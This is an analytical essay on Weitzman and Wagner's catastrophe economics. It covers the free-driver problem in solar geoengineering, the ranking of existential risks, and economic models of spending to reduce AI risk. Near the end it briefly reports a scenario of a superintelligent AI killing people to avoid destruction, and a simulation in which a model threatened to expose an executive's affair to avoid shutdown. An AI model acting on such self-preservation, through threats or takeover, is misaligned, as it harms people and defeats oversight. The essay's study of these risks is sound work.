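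Weitzman also assumed that everyone has the same λ and that harm rises linearly, and admitted that he had no strong foundation for either assumption. Without them, the vote can select the wrong amount of cooling, because votes are not weighted by how much each voter stands to lose. Suppose the country that wants 1.5°C suffers ten times as much as the others from each degree of undercooling. The best amount is then 0.8°C, but the vote still selects 0.2°C.

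Countries also differ in whether they care more about rain or heat, and a single scale of cooling can't represent both. According to Keith and Irvine, returning average rainfall to its preindustrial level would take only about two thirds of the geoengineering needed to cancel the warming influence of greenhouse gases.

It is also unclear why any country would sign. The country that wants 1.5°C loses most from the rule and could stay out, and Weitzman wrote that he had no good answer to this problem. He suggested weighting votes by population, which would let India and China, with about 35 percent of the world's people, jointly block any increase or force any reduction.

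### What Wagner and Weitzman recommend

Wagner and Weitzman do not want anyone to deploy geoengineering soon. Their opening chapter, *911*, presents it as a possible temporary complement to emissions cuts, not a replacement for them. They compare it to chemotherapy. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Geoengineering Forced Upon Us* (2015), they argue that the test is whether climate change with geoengineering is better or worse than climate change without it. They want research to answer that question, and they want international rules in place before any country feels desperate enough to act. In the 2012 essay, they described the immediate task as coordinating "international inaction".

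Wagner and Weitzman stress the danger of stopping solar geoengineering suddenly. It masks the warming effect of greenhouse gases without removing them, so if the planes stopped flying after decades of use, the masked warming would quickly appear. One study cited in the book's notes estimated that temperatures could then rise up to 20 times as fast as they do today. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) lists this "termination shock" among the technology's global catastrophic risks.

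Termination shock also strengthens a free driver's position, because after a few decades even countries that opposed the cooling would have reason to keep it going. This also makes a long interruption less likely. In *The Risk of Termination Shock from Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Andy Parker and Irvine argued that other countries could step in with backup equipment before most of the warming arrived. The low cost that creates the free-driver problem also makes this backup easier to afford.

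Wagner and Weitzman also worry that the prospect of a cheap remedy will weaken the will to cut emissions. People often call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. Wagner and Weitzman compare geoengineering to seat belts, which may encourage some people to drive faster but are still worth having. The evidence is thin. Christine Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that Germans who had learned about stratospheric particles bought more carbon offsets than those who had not, but that is weak evidence of how governments or oil companies would behave. Scott Barrett of Columbia University, writing in the 2018 Harvard Project on Climate Agreements volume, thought it more likely that failure to cut emissions would push countries towards geoengineering than the reverse.

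### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the model with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the experiment, each group of six teams played 15 rounds. Each team received 150 units of play money per round and could produce up to 15 units of a good, at a cost of 4 each. The ideal group total was 2 for two of the teams, 6 for another two and 10 for the other two. A team lost 10 units of play money for every unit the total was above or below its ideal.

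The best total for the group was 6, but theory predicted 10. The groups produced 9.8 on average, and the teams with the highest ideal supplied 86 percent of it. Combined earnings were 82 percent of the maximum. The teams with the highest ideal earned about 65 percent more than those with the lowest.

The experiment confirms that people free-drive when the rules reward it, though its rules were designed to do so. The researchers do not emphasise that free driving left the groups better off than no geoengineering, which would have earned them 75 percent of the maximum. But the experiment counted overshooting and undershooting as equally bad, and with Weitzman's three-to-one weights, producing nothing would have been better.

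In half of the sessions, Abatayo and colleagues let teams produce negative amounts to represent counter-geoengineering, which means deliberately warming the planet to cancel someone else's cooling, for example with particles that absorb sunlight. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but earnings fell to 34 percent of the maximum. Some of the loss came from teams spending money to cancel each other out, and twice as much came from large swings in the total, which was at or below zero in 23 percent of rounds and at 15 or above in 16 percent. The teams that wanted the highest total were hurt most, earning an average of 23 per round instead of 115.

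A threat that costly could also deter a free driver from starting. Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz studied this possibility in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (2019). In their model, counter-geoengineering always prevents the free-driver outcome. The countries instead fight over the temperature, agree that nobody will intervene, or cooperate on a shared amount of geoengineering, depending on how far apart their preferences are. The Bologna teams could not negotiate with each other, so the experiment shows only the first of these outcomes.

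### Could a lone country get away with it?

Weitzman wrote that a country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet "if unopposed", but critics doubt that other countries would let it proceed unopposed. Barrett expected other governments to offer to help a would-be free driver adapt to climate change, and to threaten it with trade sanctions, a military strike or counter-geoengineering if it went ahead. A strike would be practical because the planes would have to keep flying from known airfields for years. A small country could hardly continue against the wishes of the United States or China.

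This objection does not apply to the great powers, or to a smaller country that one of them protects. Katharine Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira showed in 2013 that a coalition just strong enough to deploy geoengineering would have reason to keep others out, because new members would want a say over the temperature. The most likely free driver may therefore be a small group of powerful states. Barrett thought a treaty banning geoengineering would achieve little, because the countries most likely to use it would not join. He expected wide support for a treaty that set rules for its use.

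Free driving is different from the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. The curse can occur even when everyone has the same aims. Suppose that cooling the planet would do harm, and that five governments, all wanting what is best for the world, study the question separately. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that cooling would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The governments can reduce that risk by pooling their evidence or agreeing to act only if most of them are convinced. Pooling evidence does not stop a free driver, which may already know that its preferred temperature hurts others. Both problems could occur together, because a government that misjudged the side effects would also want too much cooling.

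### From The Gamble to private companies

Weitzman died in 2019, and Wagner returned to the subject in *Geoengineering: The Gamble* (2021). He kept the low cost estimate of single-digit billions of dollars a year in the early stages, but stressed that the free-driver effect reflects only the cost of deployment, not the risks. According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, he worried most that geoengineering would deter emissions cuts. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *For Solar Geoengineering, Daunting Policy Questions Await* reports that he considered deployment close to inevitable and wanted much more research under tight rules.

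Companies were the first to act. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulfur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban. The company sells "cooling credits" and claims that each gram offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Like a free driver, it has acted without public consent, but it has released only kilograms of sulfur dioxide, far too little to change temperatures. Pinatubo released millions of tons.

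Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is a more serious venture. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and a system for spreading it, and says it will deploy only if governments ask it to. Such a company could make free driving easier, because a country could buy the technology instead of running its own research programme.

Governments have mostly moved towards bans. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Much of the support for these laws came from people who believe that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. The bans can stop a local balloon launch but not particles released elsewhere, which spread around the world. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets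 about its flights. Britain instead put about £57 million into research that year, including small outdoor experiments.

International rules remain weak. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to refrain from large-scale geoengineering, but the request isn't binding and the United States is not a party. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group. In *Hazy Ideas*, Gilman argues for an internationally agreed moratorium on deployment while research continues. A moratorium would be better suited to the present, when no government is openly preparing to deploy, than to a future in which some country badly wants to.

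These events do not yet look like free driving, because no government is known to have tried to cool the planet, although many could afford to. Low cost is clearly not enough on its own to bring about deployment. This is consistent with what Wagner and Weitzman wrote in 2012, when they said the full effect was still many years off and expected a climate disaster to set it off. But it counts against treating deployment as inevitable. Public hostility and fear of other governments' reactions do deter governments, and Weitzman's model omits both.

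## Applying the book's reasoning to other catastrophes, from 2015 to AI risk in 2026

The argument for insuring against a small chance of disaster applies to more than climate change. In an excerpt from *Climate Shock* in the magazine Ensia, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) compared climate change with seven other dangers: asteroids, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, pandemics, robots and strangelets (hypothetical strange matter that might swallow the Earth). They concluded that climate change needs attention most. They discuss all eight as existential risks, by which they mean threats to civilization as well as human extinction.

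### Why the book puts climate first

Weitzman had drawn up nearly the same list in 2009, when he presented the dismal theorem. He acknowledged that each danger might deserve its own analysis, but felt that none was as serious as climate change. He admitted that this judgment was little more than intuition, whereas the book gives reasons for it.

Wagner and Weitzman would like a benefit-cost analysis of every danger, but each may have a fat tail of its own, which makes the results hard to compare. They therefore start by setting aside dangers that look cheap to remove or too unlikely to matter. A large asteroid could end civilization, but astronomers could find and deflect every one of them. A National Academy study estimated that it would take ten years and $2 billion to $3 billion to launch a test of deflection. (NASA has since managed one for about $325 million. In 2022 its DART spacecraft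 hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit.)

Nobody has ever observed a strangelet. Researchers put the upper limit on the chance that a particle collider would create one somewhere between 0.0000002 and 0.002 percent, which Wagner and Weitzman treat as zero. They also judge the chance that self-reproducing robots take over the world to be "very, very small", without giving a figure.

Wagner and Weitzman put climate change ahead of the remaining risks, which are biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons and pandemics, on three grounds. The first is probability, since they estimated a 10 percent chance of eventual warming above 6°C. The second is the gap between effort and need. The United States spends many hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military, intelligence and security services, whose work includes guarding against nuclear terrorism, but it spends nothing comparable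 on climate policy. The third is historical precedent. Over three million years ago, the air held as much carbon dioxide as today, the seas were up to 20 metres higher, and camels lived in the high Arctic.

### Problems with the ranking

Dismissing strangelets breaks the book's own rule of multiplying probability by impact. A 0.002 percent chance, the upper limit, of killing all 7.3 billion people amounts to about 146,000 expected deaths. The true chance may well be zero, because strangelets may be impossible, but by the book's reasoning, a low probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a catastrophe.

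Wagner and Weitzman said they were no experts on the other dangers, but their view that much was already being done about them has held up poorly for pandemics. When Covid-19 arrived five years later, many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, recalls in his May lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

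Precedent is the weakest of the three grounds. In the dismal theorem, the tail gets fatter as the number of past observations falls, so a danger with no record should be the most worrying. Ranking by precedent instead favours the dangers people know best. Precedent has some use as a filter, because without evidence that a mechanism is real, any imaginable disaster would qualify. But human extinction can have no precedent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, note that people easily dismiss risks that have never materialised, however large the true risk is, and that nobody would be left to observe extinction. The warm period three million years ago is a precedent for high seas but not for the collapse of a civilization.

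Precedent also misled Wagner and Weitzman about biotechnology. They discussed mainly genetically modified crops, and were reassured that countless mutations have arisen in nature over millions of years without one taking over the world. That reassurance doesn't apply to engineered viruses. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly spreads less, but someone designing a virus isn't bound by that trade-off. Leigh describes a modified mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected and overcame vaccination.

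People who study existential risk in the strict sense have read the book differently. The philosopher Toby Ord recommended it in the reading list for *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. That same year, some effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) valued it more as an account of how warming could make other catastrophes more likely, for example through a dispute between nuclear powers over geoengineering, than as evidence that warming could kill everyone. On this view, 6°C of warming might not be an existential catastrophe, but climate policy would still reduce existential risk.

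### Several catastrophes at once

Wagner and Weitzman thought society should give each danger the attention it deserves, regardless of what it does about the others, unless policies to avert catastrophes began to use up all available resources. Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that these policies interfere with one another well before that point.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2.

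| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other still threatened, so each policy passes a benefit-cost test on its own. But society should avert only one, because paying for the first leaves people poorer, and they would then give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which costs 35 percent. Adopting policies in order of their benefit relative to cost can also lead to the wrong choice. In an example with three catastrophes, the best plan averts the second and third but not the first, even though averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost.

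This matters only for expensive policies. If each one cost 2 percent of consumption instead of 35, averting both catastrophes would clearly be best, with welfare of −2.08 compared with −3.06 for averting one. An asteroid programme costing $3 billion hardly affects the case for other policies.

How much it is worth paying to avert one catastrophe also depends on the others. In Martin and Pindyck's example, society would pay only 33 percent to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat. A second threat raises this to 40 percent because it makes people poorer and each unit of consumption more valuable. Extinction has the opposite effect, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefit. Growiec and Prettner show that people who accept that humanity might die out should discount the future more heavily, which weakens their reason to invest in preventing disasters, including extinction. The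 effect is modest at the probabilities people usually discuss. A 10 percent chance of extinction this century reduces the value of a cooler climate in 2126 by 10 percent, whereas discounting at 1 percent a year reduces it by 63 percent.

### What it is worth paying to reduce AI risk

Wagner and Weitzman gave robots a few sentences. Economists have since made a case for insurance against AI that looks much like theirs. Charles Jones of Stanford asked what the United States should pay even if it cared only about people already alive. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, reasoned that a society should keep spending until the consumption it gives up is worth as much as the lives it expects to save. If s is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

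s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones chose what he considered low values for all three. He used 0.01 for effectiveness, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. He set the risk of extinction at 1 percent over two decades. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8 percent of income. In January 2025 he wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but he changed this to "could be optimal" in the March version. The caution is appropriate because nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the risk.

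His full model gives larger figures. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn values, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of the runs. This average may not be the best choice for a government that doesn't know the true values, because each run finds the best spending for someone who does.

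Leigh said that Jones's conclusion echoes the dismal theorem but "does not rely on that theorem", though the likeness is closer than he suggested. Weitzman's formula for a society that might perish, pλ/(1 + pλ), can be rewritten as s/(1 − s) = pλ, where s is the share of consumption given up, p is the probability and λ is the value of survival in years of consumption. Jones's equation has the same form but adds a factor for how effective the spending is. Weitzman's formula assumes that the spending eliminates the danger entirely, so Jones's risk of 1 percent and value of 180 would justify giving up 64 percent of consumption.

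Jones and Weitzman differ over what anyone can know. Jones takes λ from the value that agencies place on individual lives. Using the 1,000 that Weitzman used for a civilization raises Jones's lower bound from 1.8 to 9 percent. Jones also assumes a probability of extinction. In his model, extinction either happens or doesn't, and the loss is fixed, so uncertainty about the probability matters only through its average. Weitzman's uncertainty is about how bad the outcome can get, which makes his expected loss grow without limit. Jones's argument is easier to accept because it needs no infinite quantity, but its result is only as reliable as the numbers he assumes.

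### How much risk the benefits could justify

Greenhouse gases are a by-product that nobody wants, whereas advanced AI could make people much richer and healthier. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how large a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for such benefits. The planner chooses between growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and much faster growth with a takeover that might kill everyone at once. If growth after the takeover is 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the largest acceptable probability of extinction depends almost entirely on risk aversion.

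| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(Their text gives 0.0028 percent for the middle case, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.)

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a ceiling on how well off consumption can make anyone. Growth adds little to the welfare of people near the ceiling, while extinction would take all of it away. The planner's extreme caution therefore depends on how near the ceiling people already are. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level would be one dollar a year. If the ratio were 100 instead, the same formula with risk aversion of 1.5 would allow a 6 percent chance of extinction. The finding that planners should be cautious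 still holds, but the published percentages are tiny because the implied ratio is so large.

Longer lives affect how much AI risk people would accept even more than higher incomes do. In slides from August 2025, Jones assumed that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year. People with risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of extinction of 2 percent or less for that growth. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25 percent even with risk aversion of 3, because they would otherwise die of something else. This calculation treats extinction as no worse than the separate deaths of everyone alive, which many people would dispute.

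### Estimating a danger with no record

The book's "very, very small" is hard to reconcile with many AI researchers' estimates now. A survey that Leigh cites asked 2,778 of them about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. According to Jones, the mean was above 10 percent and is more relevant to a benefit-cost analysis. Ord's estimate for this century is also about 10 percent.

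Others put the danger much lower. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 points from AI. They also list an estimate of 0.38 percent from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, and one below 0.01 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave a much higher figure, about 50 percent. On the book's first ground, probability, AI could therefore rank above climate change or far below it. These estimates are opinions, while the 10 percent chance of 6°C of warming at least came from a physical quantity that scientists have tried to measure for decades.

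*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which examines what happens when there is no such quantity, is closer to Weitzman's argument than Jones's calculation is. It cites Weitzman's work as an example of how well climate scientists can model extreme risks, because they know to measure temperatures, sea levels and species extinctions. It argues that for AI, analysts can't even list the possible disasters, let alone assign probabilities to them. It also warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, which is what ranking by precedent does.

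The dismal theorem can be applied to AI because it concerns consumption, whatever causes it to fall. But knowing even less about AI risk than about climate change doesn't necessarily give the theorem more force. Weitzman derived his fat tail from a limited number of observations. No observations bear on AI risk, so the shape of the tail comes entirely from the analyst's prior beliefs, and the theorem can't show that those are reasonable.

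As a practical substitute, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, and have had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise could lower estimates as well as raise them, because a vague fear may seem less likely once someone has to spell out every step. Underwriters still can't price disasters that nobody has thought of.

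### Objections and replies

Bryan Caplan read the book because a reader named Daniel Reeves bet $500 against his $250 that it would reverse Caplan's view on some important question of climate policy. Caplan reported on Bet On It that it hadn't, and he collected the money. His best objection was that precautions can also raise the risk of catastrophe. He wrote that aggressive climate policy might keep the world poor and prone to war, raising the chance of a third world war before 2100 from, say, 10 percent to 15 percent.

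The principle is sound, and anyone who argues from tail risks has to accept it. But the numbers are invented, and Caplan gives no reason to think that a $40 carbon price would impoverish the world that much. For AI, the objection is stronger against a long halt in development, which would delay any medical advances AI might bring, than against funding safety research. Caplan also remarked that predictions of disaster are almost always wrong, but a disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

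Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to Jones after a conference on the economics of AI. He had heard a scenario there in which a superintelligent AI kills people to stop them from destroying it. Gans argued that AI is so valuable that people are not slowing it down, so they have no reason to threaten it and it has no reason to kill them.

This answers only one scenario. In the accounts Growiec and Prettner review, AI could be dangerous without fear or hostility, because it could take the energy and materials people need to live. People also switch off particular AI systems all the time, even if they value AI in general. Leigh describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day, and threatened to reveal the executive's affair.

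Gans also reports a more damaging point from the economist Judith Chevalier, who calculated from spending on asteroid defence that society values a life at only about $750,000. With that figure, Jones's lower bound falls from 1.8 percent of income to 0.13 percent, and optimal spending in the main case of his full model falls to zero. But her estimate assumes that governments spend the right amount on asteroid defence, and Wagner and Weitzman thought they spent far too little.

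The most general objection is that this reasoning justifies unlimited spending on any tiny risk, as Nordhaus's asteroid example showed for the literal dismal theorem. Jones has a good answer if only living people count. By his approximation, the best spending in the main case is zero when the risk is below about a third of one percent, because the money would do more good elsewhere. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is close to that threshold, though it covers the rest of the century rather than just a decade or two.

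The answer weakens when the calculation includes future people. Including one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises average spending in Jones's simulations from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of output. Leigh quotes an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. If each of them counted equally, the threshold would fall almost to zero, and it would be worth spending a large part of the world's income to prevent even the book's strangelet catastrophe.
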